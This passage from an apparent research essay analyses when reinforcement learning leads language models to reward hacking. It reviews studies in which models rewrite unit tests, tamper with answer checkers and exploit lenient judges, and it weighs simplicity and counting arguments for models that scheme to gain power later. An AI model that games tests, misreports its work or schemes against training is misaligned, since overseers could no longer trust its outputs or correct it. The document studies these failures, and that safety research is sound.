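|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 57 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 530 |

The exploit nearly disappears even though it always earned full reward. If the starting shares were reversed, the exploit would rise to 97 percent and the intended solution would nearly disappear. Under the average gradient, this shift continues forever, more and more slowly, but in practice it stops when the sampled groups contain no more failures.

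In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the corresponding result for any number of tied behaviours. They confirmed it by using GRPO to train a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. The probability gradually concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, random differences in the samples determined which output it concentrated on.

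A behaviour with probability 0.1 percent appears in only 0.8 percent of groups of eight samples. Lochab and colleagues argue that the loss of a behaviour this rare is practically irreversible, since the policy almost never samples it and so cannot reinforce it. They study variety among correct solutions, but their proofs use only the rewards, so the results also apply when a correct solution and an exploit earn equal reward.

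### When the exploit pays less

If the exploit earns δ less reward than the intended solution, its log-odds fall at rate 2δp(1 − p). By symmetry with the earlier table, its share of answers takes 54/δ units of time to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent. The decline slows as the exploit becomes rare, because the policy produces fewer examples for training to discourage, so a rare exploit can persist for a long time even though it earns less reward.

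An exploit can also spread when it earns less than a perfect solution, because training reinforces behavior that earns more than the model currently does on average. If a judge accepts the exploit 60 percent of the time, it earns less than a correct answer but much more than an honest attempt that succeeds 20 percent of the time.

Headroom multiplies the rate of change in all of these cases. When the exploit pays more, its log-odds grow at 2p times the headroom. In a tie, the headroom is the failure share f, and it multiplies the difference in probabilities. When the exploit pays less, its log-odds fall at 2(1 − p) times the headroom. Headroom also limits how far the weights can move, as remaining loss does. Under gradient flow on the average reward, they can travel at most √(T × headroom) in time T. With no headroom on any task, only another pressure, such as a preference for simplicity,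 can move a model from the intended solution to the exploit.

### Reward models and judges

Early experiments on learned reward models linked optimization to exploits. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against models that predict human ratings, and graded the results with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for the humans. The score from the training reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimization. Because the training reward was still improving during the decline, the decline is an effect of unclaimed reward rather than of drift after saturation.

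In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which exploit a policy will find. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the reference. Such judges occasionally accept answers that contain no mathematics. For each of 14 known patterns of this kind, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers sampled per step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded examples per step.

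The patterns were too rare to matter in the untrained model, with only 19 examples in 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. The policy began to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's starting rate alone identified it in 2.

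The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the base model solved in about 17 percent of attempts. In seven of twelve pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. Under group normalization, an accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as it would have on an easy one.

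The size of the advantage is only part of the reason, because the judge does not always accept an exploit. A pattern gains reward on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. One judge accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems. These exploits earn much more reward than an honest attempt when the average acceptance rate is about 20 percent, but slightly less when it is 64 percent. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mostly because it correctly ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. In another run, exposure predicted that the policy would adopt a pattern that the judge accepted 30 percent of the time, but the pattern did not spread. The judge already accepted the policy's average answer 26 percent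 of the time.

The same comparison explains what happened after the first exploit took over. In six runs, a second pattern later spread too, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers use one exploit, the average reward approaches what that exploit earns, so only a pattern that earns more can displace it. Headroom therefore explains these changes even though they came late, when the policy already earned a good deal of reward.

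The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers had to add patterns to make the exploits common enough to matter. Three control runs without these patterns showed no exploitation. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast between them.

### When honest reward is scarce

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a coding experiment in which two small models earned little reward for honest work. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then worked mostly on genuine solutions until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests with a method that worked. This happened in all five repetitions for both models.

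The available reward explains why the models returned to the exploit. A separate copy of Phi-4-mini, one of the two models, solved 15 percent of new problems after training without access to the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, the other model, solved only 7 percent. Even if all its code compiled, the Phi-4-mini copy would average less than 1 point, whereas a successful exploit earns 3.5.

When the researchers replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly for the rest of the run. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to the exploit. Phi-4-mini probably still had reward left to gain on the easier problems, since it would be surprising for a model of its size to solve them all. Its run ended after 200 steps, and longer training might have changed the outcome.

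In a second test, the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 answers per step. Lower limits shortened the honest phase and brought the exploit back sooner in both models. The researchers take this as further evidence that the exploit returns because honest reward is scarce. But the limit slows the growth of honest skill without changing what a correct answer earns, so δ stays large for longer and the exploit has more time to spread.

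### What sets the onset

The softmax model implies that an exploit's starting frequency strongly affects when it takes over, and experiments partly support this. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task and let them tamper with the files that checked the answer. Only two of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to do this. The others got better at the puzzle, although the exploit would have earned them more reward. Unclaimed reward alone did not lead them to the exploit, presumably because they hardly ever tried it.

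Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. Roughly 1.2 percent of the solutions contained an exploit. Exploitation was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but it rose sharply in several models within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited the checks in 96 percent of its answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero throughout.

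They also varied the share of exploits in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. In all three small models, exploitation started later at 5 percent than at 10 or 20 percent. In one model, every share led to a final exploitation rate of about 80 percent. In the other two, the lowest share also led to a lower final rate. Competition between the exploit and improving honest skill can produce either result, depending on whether the exploit becomes dominant before honest skill catches up.

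In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a successful exploit and a correct solution earned the same full reward. The exploit could still spread because honest attempts at the medium and hard problems often failed. They found that how often a policy exploited before training was a poor guide to how quickly exploits spread when the rest of the training setup changed. Some policies that exploited more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their answers were exploits. Policies could reach that point sooner when more answers were sampled per problem, as one would expect if the policy first has to discover the exploit. They also tended to reach it sooner when easy problems came first, possibly because this left the hard problems, where honest success was rarest, together at the end.

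Deng and colleagues built a simulator of the onset that tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other answers on each problem. They fitted it to runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger one, with an average error of 11 percent. Estimating the median from five real runs gave an error of 24 percent, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 97 percent compared with four standard orderings. Since the rewards were the same in every ordering, the delay must have come from when each problem appeared and what the model had learned by then.

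These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training recipe fixed and asked which of several patterns would win, because starting frequency is most informative when little else varies. They also cite a finding from CATCH, a coding testbed with built-in loopholes, that the model's initial tendency to exploit and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when exploitation begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the type of loophole also matters. It planted known biases in judges that grade by a list of criteria, and exploitation began at substantially different times for different biases. The paper links these differences to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

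The ability to find exploits is also different from the tendency to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that two models found about 35 percent of a new set of exploits when a prompt asked them to look. Without that request, one model exploited in about 25 percent of cases and the other in fewer than 5 percent. The second model had also been slow to learn exploits in reinforcement learning, which EleutherAI suggests is related to its low unprompted rate. The relevant starting probability for the softmax model is the probability of exploiting without being asked.

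### A few unsolved tasks

A model can have an average reward near the maximum and still earn nothing on some tasks. Suppose it always solves 990 of its 1,000 training tasks and never solves the other 10. Its average reward is 0.99, so the reward curve looks saturated, but all of the reward on those 10 tasks is still unclaimed.

Suppose also that the model produces an exploit in one answer out of 1,000. On a solved task, the exploit gets the same reward as the other answers, so the group produces no policy gradient. On an unsolved task, the exploit is the only rewarded answer in its group, and its advantage is 2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight. About eight such groups would occur in 100 passes through the tasks. They would be the only groups with a policy gradient, and each would make the exploit more likely.

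The exploit could then spread from the unsolved tasks to the solved ones, because the same weights produce the answers to both. The reward would not discourage this, because the exploit earns full marks on the solved tasks too. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes such influences, and it identified the individual problems where rewarding an exploit seemed to increase exploitation elsewhere the most. Removing or repairing these few tasks may therefore reduce exploitation disproportionately.

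Tests of finished models are consistent with this account. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more often on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and exploitation rose with difficulty for most models and games. Neither study trained the models, so the results show when models use exploits but not how they learned to. A model could easily acquire this habit, though, if exploits had raised its reward during training mainly on tasks it could not solve.

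This makes a saturated average reward a less useful sign of safety, but it does not challenge the claim that exploiting a loophole requires unclaimed reward. Developers would need to check rewards task by task and not count a task as saturated when every answer fails.

### Exploits that came before saturation

A model can also learn an exploit while reward is scarce and keep it after reward saturates. In the coding experiment with rewritable tests, Phi-4-mini eventually tampered with the tests in 99.9 percent of its answers. Without access to the tests, it then solved only 1.2 percent of new problems, compared with 15 percent for the copy that never had access. Its reward was close to the maximum by then, so observing the exploit only at this stage would not show that it arose after saturation.

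Once the exploit dominates, the equal-reward case applies. Honest solutions earn no more than the exploit, and they are now rare, so any remaining failures strengthen the exploit further. Making the tasks easier would help much less at this point than at the start. Khalifa and colleagues likewise report that some models stopped solving tasks correctly as the exploit spread, even though correct solutions still earned full reward.

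Once the loophole is closed, the exploit earns less than an honest attempt, but recovery can still be slow. If the exploit now earns nothing, honest attempts succeed 15 percent of the time, and they start at 1 percent of answers, the softmax model predicts that they will take about 360 units of time to reach half of all answers. If honest attempts always succeeded, this would take 54 units.

An exploit may also be common before reinforcement learning begins, for instance because it was in the fine-tuning data, and it can then displace the intended solution without earning more reward. A model that exploits in 60 percent of its answers, solves the task in 20 percent and fails in the rest would move almost entirely to the exploit as its failures disappeared. The policy moves because the failures leave reward unclaimed, but honest solutions could have claimed all of that reward. It moves toward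 the exploit because the exploit was more common at the start.

Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), draws a related distinction between two ways a model could come to perform well in training in order to gain power later. Training might accidentally produce a goal that motivates this behavior and then reinforce it, or it might instill such a goal because that is the easiest way to improve performance. Only the second route requires that performance can still improve, since in the first the goal already exists and only has to lead to enough reward to persist. Like Hubinger, Carlsmith notes that regularization could still act on a goal that no longer affects reward, so the goal might "float around".

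## When the exploit is also the simpler solution

When a model already earns full reward on every task, only a pressure other than reward can move it from the intended solution to an exploit. Writers on AI safety often describe such pressures as a preference for simplicity, but a solution can be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Weight decay favours solutions with a small norm. The norm depends only on the size of the weights, not on the complexity of the computation they carry out.

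A solution can also be simple because it has a short description. Hubinger measures this by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith notes that this length depends on the language, so he often counts the parameters the network uses for the algorithm instead.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings behave identically, measures a solution's simplicity by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^c, where c is the learning coefficient. (Most papers write it as λ, which here stands for weight decay.) A low c means many nearby settings work almost equally well. If the loss rises quadratically with changes in k of the weights and does not depend on the rest, c is k/2.

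These measures can rank the same solutions differently, as three possible solutions for a network with ten weights show.

| Solution | Squared norm | Description | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weights match ten unrelated numbers near 0.1 | about 0.1 | Long | 5 |
| One weight equals 3, the others don't matter | 9 or more | Short | 0.5 |
| All ten weights equal 3 | 90 | Short | 5 |

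Weight decay favours the ten unrelated numbers, although they have the longest description. Similarly, in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the nuisance fit had a much smaller norm than the core feature, even though it used 360 weights and the core feature used two.

Ordinary training has no term for description length. Carlsmith thinks the most convincing reason to expect short algorithms is that they free up parameters, which the network can then use to earn more reward. This reason stops applying once there is no more reward to earn. He also mentions experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that randomly initialised networks compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. That bias could affect which solution training finds first, but it does not by itself change a network that has already converged.

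### The exchange rate between loss and simplicity

Gradient descent with weight decay lowers the total L + (λ/2)‖θ‖². Writing N for the squared norm, the exploit has the lower total when

L_exploit − L_intended < (λ/2)(N_intended − N_exploit).

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the intended solution has a squared norm of 400, which gives it a penalty of 2. An exploit with a squared norm of 300 has a penalty of 1.5, so its total of loss and penalty is lower than the intended solution's unless its loss is at least 0.5 higher. An exploit with a squared norm of 500 has a penalty of 2.5, so its total is lower only if its loss is more than 0.5 lower.

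In reinforcement learning, L is minus the average reward, so at this strength of decay, reducing the squared norm by 100 lowers the total as much as gaining half a point of average reward. With λ at 0.0001, the same reduction is equivalent to only 0.005 points. Weak decay can therefore change which of two solutions has the lower total only when their rewards are almost the same. If the rewards are equal, the solution with the smaller norm has the lower total for any λ above zero. These equivalences are only approximate for AdamW, which rescales the loss gradient but not the decay, and for GRPO, which rescales differences in reward.

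Singular learning theory gives a parallel trade-off for Bayesian learning, in which data gradually concentrate probability on certain regions of weight space. After n examples, the region around a solution has a cost of about

nL + c log n,

and most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest cost. Suppose the exploit's learning coefficient is 40 lower than that of the intended solution, but its average loss is 0.1 higher. The two costs are equal when n/log n = 40/0.1 = 400, or at about 3,200 examples. Below that number the exploit is more probable, and above it the intended solution is. If the exploit's loss is only 0.01 higher, the switch comes at about 43,000 examples.

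More data therefore works against an exploit with a higher loss, because nL grows much faster than log n. If the losses are equal, more data favours the exploit because it is simpler, and each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in its favour by 2 to the power of the difference in c. Neither effect appears in the weight-decay formula, where L is an average over the examples and λ stays fixed. More data can still change the norms, as the ungrokking experiments showed.

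### Simple policies in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian formula to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average return and the policy's own, and replaces the examples with trajectories, which are complete episodes of behaviour. Regret equals the model's headroom if the model can reach the best policy. The theorem assumes that no trajectory can beat the optimal return from its starting point, which holds in deterministic environments that the model can solve perfectly.

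They tested the theory on an agent that looks for cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in a random place in 60 percent of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs, the average learning coefficient rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these stages, and regret dropped sharply at each transition.

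The agent therefore learned the simple policy of heading for the corner first, then replaced it with a more complex one that received more reward. But when the cheese is always in the corner during training, both policies receive the same reward. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way kept going to the corner even after the cheese was moved.

In every run, the learning coefficient gradually fell after the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese. This is post-convergence drift toward simplicity in reinforcement learning, and here it changed the network's internal representation but barely changed its policy. The environment offered no exploit, though, since every policy with full reward takes a shortest path to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues also don't claim to have derived the result for gradient descent, and how closely gradient descent follows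 the Bayesian theory is still an open problem.

They also suggest that simplicity could lead to exploits in another way, through the reward model. A reward model trained on human ratings may learn a simple pattern, such as "longer answers are better", if it fits the ratings about as well as a detailed account of quality. The simplicity bias then creates a loophole, which the policy can learn to exploit during reinforcement learning because doing so earns reward.

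### Conditions for drifting into an exploit

A drift toward simplicity would also be a drift toward an exploit if:

1. the exploit earns as much reward as the intended solution;
2. one rule carries out the exploit on every task;
3. the model needs no extra check for when to use it;
4. the exploit can replace the machinery of the intended solution instead of adding to it;
5. a path of weight settings with no extra loss connects the two solutions.

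If the exploit earns less reward, training may still favor the more complex solution, and without a suitable path it may never reach the simpler one. The other conditions affect which solution is simpler. Suppose that solving every task takes a squared weight norm of 400, with 150 for the easy tasks and 250 for the hard ones. The exploit takes 50, and a check for when to use it takes 30. If each part uses separate weights, their squared norms add.

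| Behaviour | Squared norm | Penalty at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve every task | 400 | 2.00 |
| Exploit every task | 50 | 0.25 |
| Exploit where possible, but keep the ability to solve every task | 480 | 2.40 |
| Solve the easy tasks and exploit the hard ones | 230 | 1.15 |

Rewriting the tests in a programming environment may well be the simplest solution, because the same print statement passes on every problem and the model does not even need to understand the question. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, this exploit seems to have displaced Phi-4-mini's ability to solve problems honestly, although reward caused the change rather than regularization.

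An exploit that works only on some tasks is usually not the simpler solution. In the experiments by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, the judges accepted meaningless answer patterns on some problems but not on others. To use such a pattern without losing reward, a model would have to recognise the problems where it works and still solve the others. That adds to the norm, unless the exploit replaces a skill that adds a lot to the norm and that the remaining tasks don't need, as in the last row.

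Elliott and colleagues describe a more speculative case, in which acquiring resources may be simpler to represent than a tailored policy for each of many environments. The Bayesian theory could then favour it even with somewhat higher regret. Pope gives another reason to expect general rules to prevail. Every example on which a circuit produces the right output reinforces it, while a circuit for one example decays whenever training uses the others. This would also help a universal exploit, but reinforcement needs a gradient from the loss or reward, so it cannot explain a change that happens entirely after saturation. Pope had not tested the hypothesis. In the comments, Rohin Shah argued that shallow circuits usually combine gradually, and that grokking happens only where no intermediate steps exist between memorisation and the full rule.

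All these comparisons also depend on where the penalty is zero. If the penalty pulls a model toward its starting point, as a KL penalty or weight decay on an adapter does, forgetting skills the model already had does not reduce the penalty.

### Whether a path connects the two

Weight decay alone can move a network to the exploit only along a path where the norm keeps falling, even if the exploit has a much smaller norm. Suppose a classifier has one circuit for the intended solution, with a squared norm of 400, and one for a shortcut, with a squared norm of 300. The circuits use separate weights, both give the right label, and their outputs are added together. If multiplying a circuit's weights by a factor of a multiplies its output by a^k, then a circuit that produces a share s of the total output needs s^(2/k) of its full squared norm. Halfway between the two solutions, where each circuit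 produces half the output, the total squared norm is 0.5^(2/k) × 700.

| Power k | Intended circuit only | Half from each | Shortcut circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 175 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | 441 | 300 |

With k = 1, a mixture of the two circuits has the smallest norm, so weight decay would keep both. With k = 2, which is typical of two layers of weights, the norm falls steadily as the network moves toward the shortcut. With k = 3, the norm rises at first, so weight decay would block the move even though the shortcut has the smaller norm.

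The barrier could be higher for an exploit in reinforcement learning. An honest answer and an exploit are different texts, so a policy that produces each half the time needs both circuits at close to full strength. Its reward stays at the maximum, but its squared norm could approach 700. Another pressure might carry the model over this barrier. For example, if a few remaining failures make the exploit much more common, as they can in a tie, weight decay could then erode the honest circuit. The barrier would be lower if the two circuits shared weights.

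Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues found in 2023 that real networks relying on different features are often not connected by a straight line of low loss, and that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on a misleading feature. Curved low-loss paths between such networks may still exist, but the norm does not necessarily fall along them.

### Shortcuts in supervised learning

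The closest evidence that a preference for small norms can favour the wrong solution comes from image classifiers. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually agrees with the label. In one, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 percent of the training pictures showed the bird against the matching background. As networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data, their average accuracy on new pictures improved, but their accuracy on the rare combinations got worse, even when training gave those rare examples extra weight.

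They explained the effect with a linear model. A network can classify by background and memorise the exceptions, or it can classify by the bird and memorise the pictures in which the bird is hard to recognise. The small-norm solution tends to be the one that memorises fewer examples. If 50 birds stand against the wrong background and 100 are hard to recognise, the small-norm solution could be to classify by background. Based on this explanation, they discarded common examples until all combinations of bird and background were equally frequent, which improved accuracy on the rare combinations.

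In this account, the correct feature sometimes gives no clear answer. But Aahlad Puli and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can rely more on a shortcut than on the correct feature even when the correct feature always gives the right answer. They traced this to cross-entropy's tendency to maximise the margin, which is equivalent to minimising the norm of the weights for a given margin.

To see how this can happen, suppose there are 500 training examples, and the model's score must favour the right label by at least 1 on each. The correct feature has size 1 and always points to the right label. The shortcut has size 10 but points to the wrong label on 50 examples. Each example also has 10,000 random features of variance 1, which the model can use to memorise it.

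A model that uses only the correct feature needs a weight of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1. The shortcut gives the required score on 450 examples with a weight of just 0.1 and a squared norm of 0.01. On the 50 exceptions it gives a score of −1, which the random features must raise by 2. Those features have a total squared size of about 10,000 on each example, so this adds about 2²/10,000 = 0.0004 to the squared norm per exception, or 0.02 for all 50. The shortcut and the memorised exceptions together have a squared norm of about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of that of the correct rule.

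The correct rule has a much shorter description, since it requires no list of exceptions. The example therefore also shows that an exploit can have the smaller norm even if it needs extra components, provided that they add little to the norm. If the shortcut were weaker than the correct feature, with size 0.9 instead of 10, its weight alone would have a squared norm of 1.23, and the correct rule would have a smaller norm than the shortcut with its exceptions. Puli and colleagues found that changing the loss to encourage equal margins on all examples, instead of the largest possible ones, reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

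A network that relies on a shortcut may still be able to use the correct feature. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson reported in 2022 that retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset in which background and label were unrelated, was often enough to restore good performance on rare combinations of the two. The earlier layers still represented the correct feature, and the shortcut dominated mostly in the final decision. This result therefore gives only weak support to the idea that the shortcut completely replaces the correct feature, which would reduce the norm the most.

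None of these experiments started with a network that used the correct feature and tracked whether it drifted to the shortcut. They show which solution training tends to reach. This supports the claim that the wrong solution can have the smaller norm, but not the claim that a path exists from the correct solution to the wrong one.

### Whether training prefers broadly bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment could be an example of a simple rule with bad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A general habit of answering harmfully covers every topic, so it needs no check for when to apply. If training produces this habit instead of a narrow one for that reason, conditions 2 and 3 would hold for a worrying behaviour.

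In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that would avoid broad misalignment. None clearly combined better behaviour on other topics with a similar or lower training loss. The few apparent exceptions shrank with more evaluation questions, as chance differences would.

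This is some evidence that a narrow solution is hard to find by accident, though it comes from one model and one dataset. It doesn't show drift after saturation, because misalignment increased as the training loss fell across most of the models and datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the primary objective was still changing the weights. Some of the damage may also come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment even after fine-tuning on the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment.

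The broad habit is less uniform than we would expect from a single rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. That figure probably overstates how predictable individual answers are, because the analysis averaged prompts in groups and used the best-performing layer of each model.

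Li and colleagues also changed the format of some of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. If models were simply learning "be harmful", the format should matter much less.

Earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues suggested that different harmful datasets push models in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but not for medical advice and insecure code, where it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned, which would not happen if all these models shared a single bad disposition.

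In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect survives repeated training in opposite directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model stayed well behaved even through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second risky round, so the apparent stability of the safe solution had depended on answer length, a superficial feature of the data.

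They reproduced the initial misalignment, so the phenomenon is real, but their results suggest that how quickly a model changes is an unsafe guide to which solution training favors. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction of the model's weight updates. This turn appeared in the first round of risky training but not in later ones.

Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, compared the broad and narrow solutions more directly. They found the broad solution much easier to reach, based on its stability and its efficiency, which relates the loss to the norm of the weights. This suggests that the broad solution can be the simpler one in the sense that weight decay favours, but it doesn't suggest that a model would drift to it after the training loss has levelled off.

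### Simplicity and counting arguments about scheming

Simplicity plays a larger part in arguments about schemers, a term Carlsmith takes from Ajeya Cotra and uses for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. These arguments usually start with a counting argument. The intended goal and reward itself are both fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training could help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high reward, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

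Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He does not rely on the strict version because it treats every model as equally likely, and training may favor some models over others. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one, Bob may still choose a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Such a preference can outweigh even a very large imbalance. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A preference for non-schemers worth 100 steps would cancel the imbalance.

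According to the simplicity argument, a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can select a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters this could save in a model with a trillion. If the model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also has to represent honesty, if only to imitate it, so it would save only on the parameters needed to direct its behaviour toward one concept instead of another. Even with 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to specify one, so at one parameter per bit the schemer would save at most about 50 parameters.

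But a schemer has to work out that it should perform well, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes ten of the 10,000 reasoning steps available for each input, or 0.1 percent of the model's computation. He thinks this extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation very rough. The calculation may not apply to a model that can reason in parallel or remember its earlier conclusions.

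By the conditions above, a schemer could earn as much reward as an honest model, and one rule, "do well in training", covers every task. But a schemer needs an extra check and still needs every skill the tasks require, so scheming can replace only the model's goal. Scheming is therefore a much weaker candidate for a drift toward simplicity than the print-statement exploit, which can replace the whole ability to program.

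Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against the counting argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument that networks should overfit, then show that it fails. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get nearly everything else wrong, so the counting argument predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but it learned to add them correctly. To show that bad solutions were also within reach, they cite work in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

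They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities, and they argue that this makes the hazy version unsound too. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, whereas Carlsmith estimates about 25 percent for advanced models trained with standard methods.

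The parallel works against arguments that treat all functions as equally likely. But training selects weights, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones. Memorising an arbitrary answer requires some weights to take particular values, while a general rule leaves more of them free. If we count weight settings instead of functions, we should therefore expect networks to generalise often, as they do. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes counting arguments as applying only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Functions that generalise are rarer, but the larger volume of weight space they occupy is a strong reason to expect them.

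Belrose and Pope similarly parody the simplicity argument by claiming that an overfitted network could give the same answer to every input outside its training data, which is simpler than following the correct rule. The parody leaves out that the network must also store the training answers and recognise the inputs they belong to. The simplicity argument for scheming has the same kind of flaw because it includes the schemer's goal but not the reasoning that connects the goal to good behaviour. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

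Another exchange in the comments concerned CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco et al. trained an agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough for the agent to learn to seek it. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent did not learn one. A small difference in reward outweighed any advantage in simplicity that "go right" had. Another commenter objected that this does not carry over to a capable schemer, which would also behave correctly in the altered episodes, so no training episode would distinguish its goal from the intended one.

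Under that objection, the two solutions again tie in reward, and the question is which one occupies more volume. If 50 parameters determine a schemer's goal but their values don't affect its behaviour in training, they can vary freely, which lowers the learning coefficient by up to 25. But each additional weight that must take a particular value for the model to scheme raises the coefficient by 0.5, so 50 such weights would cancel the advantage. A model that already plans and reasons about its situation for other purposes might need few additional weights, while one that must learn to do so only for scheming would probably need far more than 50.

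## Which pressures act in the training of large language models

Post-convergence drift requires a primary objective with almost no gradient left and another pressure strong enough to move the weights before training ends. The standard grokking experiments had both, but most stages of large language model training have only one. During pretraining, weight decay acts quickly enough to matter, but the loss stays far from zero. During fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the objective can saturate on part of the data, but weight decay hardly moves the weights.

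### Pretraining does not saturate

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and it usually sees each passage only once. Text is only partly predictable, so the loss has a floor well above zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that even an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens with a well-tuned recipe would have a loss of 3.43 on new text. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 3 percent. More text lowers the loss considerably but cannot bring it near zero.

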